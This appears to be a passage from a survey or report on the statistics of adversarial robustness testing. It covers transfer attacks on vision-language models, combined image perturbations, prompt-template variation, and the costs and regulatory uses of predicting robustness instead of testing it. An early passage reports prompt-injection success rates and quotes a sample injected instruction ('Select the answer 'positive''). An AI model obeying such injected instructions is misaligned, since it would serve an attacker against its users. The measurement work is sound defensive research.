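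StandardOne-8B failed most often under common changes and least often under optimised ones. The second result does not show that it resists attacks well, because nobody searched for changes that fool StandardOne-8B itself. Lan and colleagues optimised the changes to fool the first three models, then gave the same images to the others. A model can do well on this test simply because it works differently from those three.

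Results within one family of models support this interpretation. The optimised images fooled OneJev-4B in 39.8% of cases but OneJev-9B in only 6.3%. They fooled Imajev-4B, one of the models used to make them, in 77.7% of cases and the larger Imajev-9B in 10.6%. Three of the ten models that weren't used to make the images were also fooled less often than StandardOne-8B.

OneJev-4B and StandardOne-8B are a fairer comparison, because neither was used to make the images. StandardOne-8B did worse than OneJev-4B under common changes and much better under optimised ones. But OneJev-4B may resemble the first three models more closely. The sizes of the success rates for the two kinds of change can't be compared either, because a common change counts as successful if any of 25 altered images causes an error, while the optimised attack is tried with only one image.

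The question format can matter as much as the model. Lan and colleagues tested images optimised for an attack on questions that ask the model to choose an option. The images fooled Visual-Jev-4B in 82.8% of cases with that format, but in 10.8% when it was asked to judge whether statements were true. For OneJev-4B, the format made almost no difference.

The text results show that a fixed correction for each model can fail. Lan and colleagues altered texts using a model called Jev and gave them to five other models. On a task that asks whether a text contains a hidden instruction, the checked success rate was 36.0% for OpenJEV and 2.7% for AutoTrust. On exam questions in the same yes-or-no format, it was 13.5% for OpenJEV and 15.4% for AutoTrust. A correction based on the first task would predict that OpenJEV is far more vulnerable than AutoTrust on the second, where their rates were nearly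 equal.

A model's resistance to altered wording was also a poor predictor of its resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker adds an instruction such as "Select the answer 'positive'". On a selected set of difficult texts, altered wording had its lowest success rate among the 30 models, 11.4%, against a small model called GLiNER2.5-Decide. Injected instructions made the same model give the attacker's chosen answer in 55.3% of cases. The low rate for altered wording is also weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because the model answered only half of the original questions correctly. Its accuracy after the wording changes was 46.8%, compared with 77.9% for OpenAI's decision model.

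### Why averages are easier to predict

An average over several perturbations can be predictable even when the results for each one are not. Suppose two models have these accuracies:

| | Fog | Blur | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 85% | 55% | 70% |
| Model Q | 60% | 80% | 70% |

A predictor that gives both models 72.5% for fog and 67.5% for blur is off by 12.5 points in every case. But its errors cancel within each model, so it predicts both averages exactly. Those averages would not show someone choosing a model for a foggy harbour that model P is 25 points better in fog.

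A predictor's errors partly cancel when averaged over many perturbations, even if they are unrelated to one another. If a predictor is typically 8 points off for each of 15 corruptions and the errors are independent, it will typically be only 8/√15, or about 2, points off for the average. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, so averaging doesn't help with a new model that is more fragile than expected under every corruption.

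Among Jung's networks, for example, the rankings under different corruptions were mostly uncorrelated, but the networks chosen for clean accuracy came within 1.7 points of the best possible average over all corruptions. Clean accuracy was therefore a good way to choose a network for average performance, but that network could be a poor choice for a camera that mainly has to deal with blur.

Averages over tasks can hide differences in the same way. Under common image changes, StandardOne-8B had the highest checked success rate of the five models on four of the five image datasets. On FinQA, whose images are financial tables, it had the lowest, at 23.8%, while the other four ranged from 55.0% to 83.3%. A company that used the overall figure to choose a model for reading financial tables would have rejected the most robust of the five for that task.

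## How much can be saved by testing a part and predicting the rest?

A tester who runs some perturbation tests and predicts the rest can avoid more than half of the model runs for combinations of three perturbations, and about 98% of the runs for a language model with 100 prompt templates. These methods can distinguish two models trained on the same dataset because they use test results from each model, whereas Dang's predictor uses only the data. However, a tester could get part of these savings by running every test on fewer inputs.

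### How combinations multiply

Suppose a tester wants to measure how well a traffic-sign classifier works under darkness, blur and overexposure together. Each perturbation has six levels, from 0 (absent) to 5 (severe), which makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. One of them has no perturbation, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three. Blurring a darkened image can give a different result from darkening a blurred one, and if each order is counted separately, the total is 916.

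Arif and colleagues built a program called TestifAI that runs only the tests with at most two perturbations and predicts the rest.

| Perturbations | All combinations | Tests with at most two perturbations | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 216 | 91 | 42% |
| 4 | 1,296 | 171 | 13% |
| 5 | 7,776 | 276 | 4% |
| 15 | about 470 billion | 2,701 | almost none |

The last row covers the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C. At that scale, testing the pairs alone takes a lot of compute. Running 2,701 tests on 50,000 images takes 135 million model runs, 36 times as many as the standard benchmark. Arif and colleagues tried their method only on three and four perturbations.

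### When the single results are enough

If perturbations act independently, a tester doesn't need to test pairs and can multiply the accuracies under single perturbations instead. In an example from Arif and colleagues, accuracy is 90% under one perturbation, 80% under a second and 70% under a third. The expected accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% under the first two together and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% under all three.

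Real perturbations can depart from this in either direction. If the 10% and the 20% of images that fail are all among the 30%, accuracy under all three perturbations combined could be as high as 70%. If each perturbation removes information that the model needs to cope with the others, accuracy could be far below 50%. For example, a sign might be readable when it is dark or blurred, but not both.

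To check for independence, the tester runs the pairs and compares each measured accuracy with the product of the two single accuracies. Each pair adds this amount to a total:

(measured accuracy − product)² / (product × (1 − product) / N)

where N is the number of inputs. If the product is 0.72, the measured accuracy is 0.75 and N is 1,000, the pair adds 4.5. Under independence a pair adds 1 on average, so the 75 pairs should add up to about 75, and chance alone would produce a total above 96 only 5% of the time. With 10,000 images, a difference of one point on every pair is enough to reject independence, although an error of one point hardly matters. The sizes of the differences are therefore more useful to a tester than the verdict.

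Multiplying accuracies also goes wrong when the model makes errors on unperturbed inputs, because the product counts those errors once for each perturbation. The object detector in Arif and colleagues' driving benchmark has an accuracy of 82.2% on unperturbed inputs. Three perturbations that had no effect, alone or combined, would leave its accuracy at 82.2%, but multiplying the three accuracies gives 0.822³, or 55.5%.

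The remedy is to divide each accuracy r by the clean accuracy c, which gives the share of correct answers that survive the perturbation. Multiplying the three shares and then multiplying by c gives

c × (r₁/c) × (r₂/c) × (r₃/c) = r₁r₂r₃ / c²

With a clean accuracy of 95%, the estimate in the example rises from 50.4% to 55.8%, assuming that no perturbation turns a wrong answer into a right one. Arif and colleagues use the raw accuracies in their independence test. On the driving benchmark, two harmless perturbations would therefore appear to depend strongly on each other, because the product of their accuracies is 67.6% and the measured accuracy is 82.2%.

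### Predicting three perturbations from two

Arif and colleagues did not rely on independence in their experiments. They used a random forest, which can learn from the pairs how perturbations interact:

1. The tester chooses the perturbations and their severity levels.
2. TestifAI runs every test with at most two perturbations and records whether the model was right on each perturbed input.
3. It fits a forest of 100 trees to these records. The forest receives only the severity levels, such as (2, 4, 0), and estimates the probability of a correct answer.
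4. The tester asks about a region, such as every combination with zoom above level 2, and TestifAI averages the measured and predicted accuracies in it.

To measure the errors, Arif and colleagues also ran every combination on five benchmarks: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), driving scenes, traffic signs, and question pairs that a language model judges as equivalent or not. They report an aggregate error of less than 7%. On CIFAR-10 and the question pairs, every prediction was within 5 points of the measured accuracy. Errors were larger on the digits and traffic signs.

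These figures include the tests that the forest was trained on. Over 90% of the errors across all 216 combinations were within 10 points, but 91 of the combinations were in the training data and had errors near zero. If all the larger errors were among the other 125, up to 17% of the predictions for those combinations could be more than 10 points off. Averages over all 216 combinations understate prediction errors for the same reason, since 125 predictions that were each 10 points too high would raise the overall average by only 5.8 points.

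The region where all three perturbations are at level 3 or above is a better test because it contains no training data. It is also where a tester has most reason to worry about the model. The largest error in the predicted average accuracy for this region was 10.9 percentage points.

The forest probably overestimates robustness to more than two perturbations at once. A random forest can't predict an accuracy below the lowest one in its training data, and these data contain no tests with more than two perturbations. Measured accuracies fell as Arif and colleagues combined more perturbations. Suppose the most severe pairs give accuracies of 55%, 60% and 65%, and all three perturbations together give 40%. The prediction would be at least 55%, which is at least 15 points too high. The signs of the published errors can't be used to check for overestimation, because the paper defines an error as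 predicted minus measured accuracy but describes positive errors as underestimates.

Two design choices may also affect the results. Arif and colleagues chose the forest's settings by their error on real tests with three perturbations, but a user who wants to avoid those tests would not have their results. They also let every tree use all the training data and all the severity levels at each split, so the trees must be nearly identical, and averaging 100 of them adds little to a single tree. They do not compare the forest with the multiplication rule, which can predict accuracies below those of the pairs, so it is unclear how much the forest improves on that rule.

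Arif and colleagues trained the forest on the same number of tests, chosen either by starting with single perturbations and then pairs or at random from all combinations. The first method consistently gave lower errors on the remaining tests. With four perturbations, adding some tests that combined three of them improved the predictions further. A tester can also use a few of these three-perturbation tests to check the forest before relying on it.

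Combined perturbations can make an image unrecognisable, in which case a wrong answer doesn't show that the model is fragile. Arif and colleagues suggest excluding such combinations using the Kernel Inception Distance, which measures how much a set of altered images differs from the originals. TestifAI can predict this distance in the same way as accuracy. But on CIFAR-10, the researchers found that a recognisable image and an unrecognisable one can have the same score, so someone still has to look at examples.

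### Early stopping, and a simpler way to save

TestifAI saves further runs by stopping a test early. It feeds the model 100 inputs at a time, computes the accuracy on each batch, and stops when the last three changes between batches are all below 0.005. Accuracy on 100 inputs is always a whole number of percentage points, so the test stops early only if four batches in a row have the same accuracy. This is likely only when the model gets almost everything right or almost everything wrong.

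This may explain why early stopping saved many runs on some benchmarks and none on the question pairs, where the model's accuracy starts at 91.2% and falls only moderately:

| Benchmark | Runs for all 216 combinations | Runs for at most two perturbations | With early stopping | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2.2 million | 900,000 | 600,000 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.2 million | 900,000 | 845,000 | 61% |
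| Driving scenes | 216,000 | 90,000 | 58,000 | 73% |
| Traffic signs | 2.7 million | 1.1 million | 458,000 | 83% |
| Question pairs | 108,000 | 45,000 | 45,000 | 58% |

The number of runs is not always a good measure of how long testing takes. For the digits, Arif and colleagues report that perturbing the images took 77 times as long as running the small network on them. A tester could store the perturbed digits and reuse them on later models, and avoiding runs with TestifAI would then save little time. For larger models, running the model usually takes most of the time. Testing every combination on the question pairs took about 47 hours.

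A tester could also run all 216 combinations on a random sample of the images. The 600,000 runs that TestifAI used on the digits would cover about 2,800 images per combination. Each accuracy would then have a standard error (the typical error from using a sample) of less than one point, and the tester would not need a forest. The 458,000 runs on traffic signs would cover about 2,100 images per combination, with a standard error of at most 1.1 points. Both standard errors are much smaller than the errors the forest can make on severe combinations. Arif and colleagues compared their choice of tests with choosing tests at random, but not with sampling images at random.

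A tester who needs only an average over a region can use even fewer runs, each with a random combination from the region and a random image. With 10,000 such runs, the standard error is at most half a percentage point, whether the region has 27 combinations or 27 million. TestifAI has an advantage when the tester wants an estimate for every combination and there are too many to run each one even a few hundred times. With five perturbations, for example, testing 300 images per combination would take 2.3 million runs.

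### Calculating robustness from the slope

Average-case robustness is the share of random changes to an input that leave the model's answer the same. Random noise has no list of combinations to shorten, and Han and colleagues needed about 10,000 noisy copies of each image to measure this share by sampling. They therefore developed a way to calculate it from how steeply the model's scores change around the image.

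The calculation uses the margin, which is the gap between the model's score for the class it chose and its score for a rival class. The answer changes when the margin falls below zero. Suppose the margin rises and falls in a straight line as the pixel values change, and that the noise on each pixel is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With two classes, the probability that the answer survives is

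Φ(margin / (σ × slope))

where Φ is the normal-curve function from earlier sections and the slope is the length of the margin's gradient. If the margin is 2 and the slope is 10, the answer survives 97.7% of the time at σ = 0.1 and 84.1% at σ = 0.2.

In a ten-class problem, an image has nine rival classes, and the same noise can push it across the boundaries with several of them at once. Adding up the nine failure probabilities would count such noise more than once. Han and colleagues avoid this by using a nine-dimensional normal distribution, with one dimension for each rival class, that accounts for how much the boundaries point in the same direction. This method still requires some sampling, but in nine dimensions instead of the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 image, and without running the network.

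There are two versions of the method. One takes the margins and slopes at the original image. The other averages them over a few noisy copies, so that they describe a wider neighbourhood. Han and colleagues timed both on 50 CIFAR-10 images:

| Method | Noisy copies per image | Time on a CPU | Time on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 10,000 | 1 h 41 min | 20 min |
| Slope at the image | none | 8 s | 2 s |
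| Slope averaged over noisy copies | 5 | 41 s | 6 s |

These times imply that using the slope at the image is about 600 to 760 times as fast as sampling, and the averaged version is about 150 to 200 times as fast. The paper's text gives speed-ups of only 35 and 17 times, which don't match its table.

The averaged version was the more accurate of the two, but Han and colleagues measured its accuracy with 500 noisy copies per image and its running time with only five. They report that the estimate stabilizes at around five copies. If a user needed 500 and the running time grew in proportion, the averaged version would take over an hour on a CPU and save only about a third of the time.

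Both versions become less accurate as the noise grows, because a network's scores follow a straight line only for small changes to the input. They stay accurate at higher noise levels for networks that Han and colleagues trained to have small gradients, so the method works best on models that are already fairly robust. The model's confidence score, which takes no extra computation, was a poor substitute.

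The savings also depend on whether the tester wants the robustness of one image or the average over a test set. Estimating one image's robustness by sampling takes thousands of runs, so using the slope saves a lot of computation. Estimating the average over 10,000 images takes only one noisy copy of each, with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. Calculating even one slope per image takes about three times as much computation as that, because it needs a backward pass through the network as well as a forward one.

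Estimating a model's robustness on individual images can show where it is weak. On CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues found that one network was much more robust on frogs than on aeroplanes. Images with low robustness tended to have neutral colours and an object that resembled its background. They trained a small network to distinguish high-robustness images from low-robustness ones, and it was right on 92% of new images. Visible properties of an image can therefore help predict how vulnerable a given model is on it, but only after someone has estimated that model's robustness on many other images.

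### Many prompts for one language model

A language model's accuracy can change with the prompt template, the fixed wording that surrounds each question. Testing 100 templates on every question takes 100 times as many runs as testing one. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, a method that tests a small sample of the template-question pairs and estimates the results for the rest.

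PromptEval uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. An examiner who gives students different questions can still compare the students by estimating the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each student. As Fabra-Boluda, Ferri and colleagues explain in *Robustness Testing of Machine Learning Families using Instance-level IRT-Difficulty* (2022), a student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. In PromptEval, each template takes the place of a student:

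probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ describes how well the model does with the template, and β is the difficulty of the question. With a template of θ = 1, the model has a 73% chance of answering correctly when β = 0 and a 27% chance when β = 2. With a worse template, where θ = 0, the chances are 50% and 12%.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose pairs of templates and questions so that every template gets about the same number of runs, and so does every question.
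2. Run the model on these pairs and record which answers are correct.
3. Fit θ for every template and β for every question.
4. For each template, combine the recorded answers with the predicted probabilities for the questions it has not been run on.

If the model got 6 of 8 questions right with one template, and the formula predicts an average accuracy of 70% on the other 92, the estimated accuracy for that template is (6 + 0.70 × 92) / 100 = 70.4%. Sorting the estimates for all templates gives the median accuracy and the accuracy with unusually good or bad templates.

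*Beyond the Singular*, a 2025 paper on repeated generations, points out that for a single model the formula is another way to write the probability of a correct answer to each prompt. PromptEval saves runs because it uses the same question difficulties for every template. With 100 templates and 100 questions, it estimates about 200 numbers instead of 10,000. The more elaborate versions also use an embedding of each template's text, so results for one template help estimate results for similar ones.

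Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on three benchmarks, with 11 to 16 open models each and at least 100 templates per task. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, PromptEval accurately estimated how accuracy was distributed across 100 templates using about as many runs as two ordinary evaluations, 98% fewer than full testing. For accuracy with the median template, 200 runs per task were enough, in most cases less than 1% of the runs needed for full testing. Accuracy with the worst and best templates was harder to estimate and needed more runs.

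All versions of PromptEval did much better than a plain average of each template's recorded answers. But the plain average is a weak baseline. With 200 runs and 100 templates, each template gets two questions, so its average can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

A harder baseline to beat would use the average over all 200 runs as the estimate for every template. If the true average is 70%, this estimate has a standard error of about 3 points. On MMLU, the best and worst templates typically differed by around 10 points within a subject, so the average would often be close to the median. Maia Polo and colleagues don't report this comparison, so their good results for the median are weak evidence for the formula. The formula is also least accurate for the bad templates, which matter most for robustness.

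The formula also assumes that a template that helps on one question helps on every question. This assumption suits fixed templates better than the free rewordings that Cao and colleagues studied, where each request had its own best and worst wording. PromptEval estimates how accuracy varies between templates, not how consistent the outputs are.

The same method works for language models that grade other models' answers. Maia Polo and colleagues wrote 100 versions of the instructions for one such judge, GPT-4o-mini, and estimated the distribution of its scores from 2% of the runs. The ranking of the four models it graded changed with 36% of the versions. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) extends the approach to ratings on a scale. It gives each version of the judge's prompt, such as one with a typo or a paraphrase, its own parameters, but gives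 each answer a single quality value that all versions share. This separates differences between the versions from differences between the answers.

### Perturbations outside the tests

All three methods depend on observing how the model responds to a change. TestifAI runs each perturbation alone and in pairs, PromptEval runs each template on a few questions, and a slope is the model's response to a very small change in the pixels. None of them can predict the effect of a different kind of change. A forest fitted to darkness, blur and overexposure has no input for snow. Adding snow at five levels would take 80 more tests, 5 with snow alone and 75 with snow and one other perturbation.

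Results for the other perturbations can't reliably fill this gap, since the rankings of Jung's image classifiers under 15 corruptions were mostly uncorrelated with each other. Han and colleagues show how to adapt the slope method to noise that is correlated between pixels, but the adapted method still assumes random changes centred on the original image, so it doesn't suit fog, which lightens the whole picture. Arif and colleagues say that TestifAI doesn't apply to attacks that follow the model's gradients, because such attacks have no meaningful set of severity levels to combine.

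PromptEval could in principle estimate performance on a template it has never run, because its more elaborate versions calculate θ from the template's text. But Maia Polo and colleagues limit the method to a fixed pool of templates, and they say that choosing the pool is the main remaining difficulty. If every template in the pool is in fluent English, the estimated worst case is weak evidence of how a model will perform for a user who writes in broken English or mixes two languages.

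## When is a prediction worth more than a test?

A prediction is worth more than a test when someone needs rough figures for many datasets and a wrong figure does little harm. A test is usually worth more for evaluating a single model or deciding whether to deploy one, because a predictor takes a lot of work to build and its error on unfamiliar data is hard to check. The running times that Dang and colleagues published for text classifiers provide a basis for roughly calculating when a prediction becomes worth more than a test.

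### Minutes against hours

Dang and colleagues timed both routes for one model fine-tuned on 900 texts.

| Route | Step | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Compute the 13 features | 152.48 |
| | Run the random forest | 0.18 |
| | Published total | 153.02 |
| Test | Fine-tune the model | 130.51 |
| | Attack it on 100 texts | 4,677.32 |
| | Total | 4,807.83 |

The prediction is 31.4 times as fast as the test, at the low end of the claimed 30-fold to 193-fold saving. The attacks take 97% of the testing time, so the saving is almost the same for someone who intends to fine-tune the model anyway. If computing the features took just as long in the 193-fold case, the test would take about eight hours. That is plausible for long texts, which need many more queries per attack.

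### Paying for the predictor

These times leave out the cost of building the predictor. Each of the N datasets it learns from needs a full test and a set of features, which takes 4,960 seconds. Each later prediction saves 4,655 seconds. The predictor therefore pays for itself after

N × 4,960 / 4,655 ≈ 1.07 × N

further datasets. Dang and colleagues used 500 datasets, so the break-even point is about 533. At these speeds, building the predictor would take nearly 29 days of computation, and a new type of model would need another 500 tests, although the builder could reuse the features.

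However, Dang and colleagues report that they produced all 500 rows in 72 hours, or about 518 seconds per row. They don't explain the difference. They may have run about ten tests at a time, though they list only one graphics processor. If a typical row took 518 seconds, the test took about 366 of them. Prediction would then be only 2.4 times as fast as testing, and the break-even point would rise to about 1,200 datasets.

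A slower test doesn't lower the break-even point below N, because it increases the time needed to build the predictor as much as the time saved by using it. The calculation changes only if the test results already exist. A company that had attacked 500 of its classifiers for other reasons would only need to compute the features, which takes about 21 hours, and would recover that time after 17 predictions. Few organisations fine-tune classifiers on 500 different datasets, but a service that trains one for each customer might.

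### How many attacks is a prediction worth?

A test on a sample of texts also has an error. Suppose an attack succeeds on a share p of all texts, and a tester estimates p by attacking n random ones. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and for a normal distribution the mean absolute error is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times as large. Setting that equal to a predictor's mean absolute error, e, gives the number of attacked texts that would be equally accurate:

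n = 2p(1 − p) / (π × e²)

For BERT on new corpora, e was 0.045, so n is 79 if the attack success rate p is 50%. The exact rate matters little here. Dang's percentage errors suggest an average rate of about 45%, and Qin and colleagues measured 52.7% across 20 public classifiers. Either rate gives an n of 78.

Fine-tuning the model and attacking 79 texts would take about 3,826 seconds, so at equal accuracy the prediction is 25 times as fast. This figure is a rough calculation from the published times, and Dang and colleagues do not report it themselves. It assumes that the texts are a random sample, that attack time is proportional to the number of texts, and that the four attacks succeed and fail on the same texts.

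The last assumption favours the predictor. If the four attacks succeeded independently, averaging them would cancel much of the sampling error, so about 20 texts would be enough and the saving would fall to 7-fold. The true saving is probably somewhere in between.

However, the 4.5-point figure overstates the predictor's own error, because it includes sampling error from the 100-text tests the predictor was measured against. If those tests were typically off by 3 points, the predictor's own error would be about 3.4 points, and it would be as accurate as a test on about 140 attacked texts.

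A tester can reduce sampling error by attacking more texts:

| Method | Typical error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, new corpus | 4.5 points | 2.6 minutes |
| Attack 25 texts | 8.0 points | 22 minutes |
| Attack 100 texts | 4.0 points | 1.3 hours |
| Attack 400 texts | 2.0 points | 5.2 hours |
| Attack 1,600 texts | 1.0 point | 21 hours |

If a predictor's formula is wrong for an unfamiliar dataset, correcting it requires tests on more kinds of data. Computing the features more carefully, or on more texts from the same source, won't fix the formula.

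The user also doesn't know how large a prediction's error is in a particular case, whereas a test on a random sample comes with a margin of error. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a guide to evaluating language models that write software, recommends sampling until that margin is small enough or the budget runs out.

Averaging a prediction with the result from 79 attacked texts would reduce the typical error from 4.5 points to 3.2, if the predictor has no consistent bias and its error is independent of the test's. Testing alone would need about twice as many texts to reach the same error.

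### A pass mark of 40%

Suppose a company has fine-tuned 1,000 classifiers on different datasets and considers a model safe if fewer than 40% of attacks succeed. The true attack success rates range from 22% to 58% in steps of 4 points, with 100 models at each rate, so 500 models are safe. The company estimates these rates with an unbiased predictor whose errors are normally distributed, with a mean absolute error of 4.5 points.

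If the company passes every model with a predicted rate below 40%, it passes 55 of the 500 unsafe models and fails 55 of the 500 safe ones. About two-thirds of these mistakes involve models at 38% or 42%. The company can pass fewer unsafe models by lowering the 40% cutoff, but it then fails more safe ones. In the last three columns, failing a safe model counts as a loss of 1 unit, and passing an unsafe one counts as a loss of 1, 10 or 100.

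| Rule | Unsafe models passed | Safe models failed | Total cost at 1 | At 10 | At 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass if predicted below 40% | 55 | 55 | 110 | 605 | 5,555 |
| Pass if predicted below 35% | 14 | 139 | 153 | 279 | 1,539 |
| Pass if predicted below 30% | 2 | 250 | 252 | 270 | 450 |
| Fail every model | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

When failing a safe model is as bad as passing an unsafe one, the obvious pass mark works well. When passing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad, the best of these rules is only slightly better than rejecting every model, so the prediction has little value. Testing each model by attacking 1,600 texts would do far better. With a pass mark of 38%, that test would fail about 50 safe models and pass almost no unsafe ones, for a total penalty of about 55, counting each failed safe model as 1.

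Testing all 1,000 models that thoroughly would take more than two years of computation. The company could instead accept the prediction when it is below 30% or above 50%, and test only the models in between. It would test about half the models and make six or seven mistakes in each direction. This would save more than 10,000 hours, many times the time needed to build the predictor.

All of this depends on the predictor being unbiased, but Dang's was off by almost 7 points in one direction on DistilBERT, a type of model it had not been fitted to. If every prediction in the example were 7 points too low, the 40% rule would pass 181 unsafe models instead of 55. Even if the middle group were tested, about 25 unsafe models would pass without a test. Testing a random sample of the models the predictor passes would help reveal such a bias.

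### Ranking datasets before training

A developer choosing among 20 training datasets could score them all in 51 minutes if a suitable predictor already existed, while training a model on each and attacking it would take 27 hours. A wrong choice usually does limited damage because the developer can still test the final model.

The predictor is more likely to rank two datasets correctly when their true attack success rates are further apart. If its errors were independent and averaged 4.5 points, it would rank them correctly 99% of the time for a 20-point difference, about 90% for a 10-point difference and about 60% for a 2-point difference. Guessing would be right half the time. Two cleaned versions of one dataset would probably differ only slightly, but the predictor's errors for them might be similar and partly cancel out.

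### Choosing what to test first

Testers can also use predictions to decide which models to test first. If the company in the example had time to test only 100 of its 1,000 models and chose them at random, about 50 would be unsafe. If it chose the 100 with the highest predicted rates, almost all would be unsafe, and 57 would be from the most vulnerable group. If the company eventually tests every model, a wrong prediction only delays the discovery of a problem.

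Evaluators of language models already do something similar, but they use tests that need little compute instead of predictions from data. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes Flash-HELM, a procedure that runs a small evaluation on every model and reserves the rest of the compute budget for the leading candidates. In the research behind it, cutting the computation by a factor of 100 to 200 barely changed the models' ranking.

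The order of testing should depend on both the predicted likelihood of a failure and the harm it would do. A dataset predictor doesn't estimate harm, so a model that routes medical complaints may be worth testing early even if its predicted attack success rate is low.

### Approving a model

Approving a model is the least suitable use of a prediction, because passing an unsafe model usually does more harm than rejecting a safe one, and the decision may never be checked afterwards. The required failure rate can also be far below any predictor's error. A prediction with an error of 4.5 percentage points can't show that a model fails less than once in 100,000 inputs. Showing this by testing takes about 300,000 independent tests without an error, because a model that makes no errors in n independent tests has a true error rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

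Rare failures can be hard to measure even with a large test. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine mathematics problems by varying the numbers in them. For some combinations of model and problem, failures were too rare to estimate within a feasible budget, so the study excluded those combinations from its results.

European rules also call for evidence from tests. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which can include software for deciding on promotions, to have an "appropriate level" of robustness. The European Commission's *Article 15* sets no numerical threshold, but it lists adversarial examples among the weaknesses that technical measures must address where appropriate. According to the European Commission's *Annex 4*, the provider's technical documentation must include robustness metrics, test logs, and test reports dated and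 signed by the people responsible. A prediction could help explain why a provider chose certain tests, but it can't supply the required test records. In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), advises providers to set metrics and thresholds, run experiments, record the results and then decide whether the system is robust enough. In one example, the provider of a system that detects false police reports randomly changes 5% of the words in each report and checks how the system responds.

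The detailed standards are still incomplete. The European Commission has requested standards on robustness, among other subjects, according to its *General FAQ*. A comment period for the draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, ended on 6 January 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025). iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the planned publication date for a separate draft on cybersecurity. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act. It moved the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

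### What testing a language model costs now

When questions have short answers, testing can cost so little that a prediction would save little money. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) examined whether emotional content sways models that should be applying rules. Its main experiment used 16,564 calls to eight models and cost $5.35, and follow-up experiments cost about $45.

Larger studies are still affordable for many organisations. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied typos, extra characters, added context and paraphrases to eight benchmarks, in more than 1,800 runs. Each run on an open-weight model took 5 to 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and they estimate a total of 300 processor-hours for those models. At $2.50 an hour, the rate Hugging Face uses for a slightly older processor, that would be about $750.

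The results also show why a developer might prefer to run the tests. A single perturbation changed the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful change to individual words lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by an average of 6.5 points, while the most harmful padding with extra characters lowered it by 1.9. The corresponding drops for Llama 3.1 8B were 9.4 and 21.6 points. Dataset properties alone can't reveal this difference between the models, and finding it by testing took only a modest amount of computation.

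Agents are much more expensive to test. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as finding information on websites or repairing a program. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, or $1.84 each. That is over 5,000 times the average cost of a call in *The Paradox of Robustness*. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), running one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks costs a median of about $800.

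Those figures cover one attempt per task, without perturbations. Hugging Face estimates that eight attempts per task would raise the $40,000 to about $320,000. At the same prices, testing 24 versions of each task, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did with each question, would cost $960,000. The cost may be even higher, because *AgentPerturb* (2026) found that agents that succeed despite a perturbation can use substantially more computation. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026), some testers said they also now get far less time to study new models before release.

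Testing on fewer tasks saves less for agents than for ordinary questions. Hugging Face reports that using only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved cuts the work by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and preserves the agents' ranking. If the same reduction worked for perturbed tasks, which is uncertain, the $960,000 cost would fall to between about $270,000 and $480,000.

An accurate predictor could therefore save the most money per use on agents, but it would also be expensive to build. Testing 500 agents at $800 each to obtain training data would cost $400,000, even without any perturbations. The predictor would have to replace more than 500 further tests to recover its cost, and agents and their tasks may change before then.
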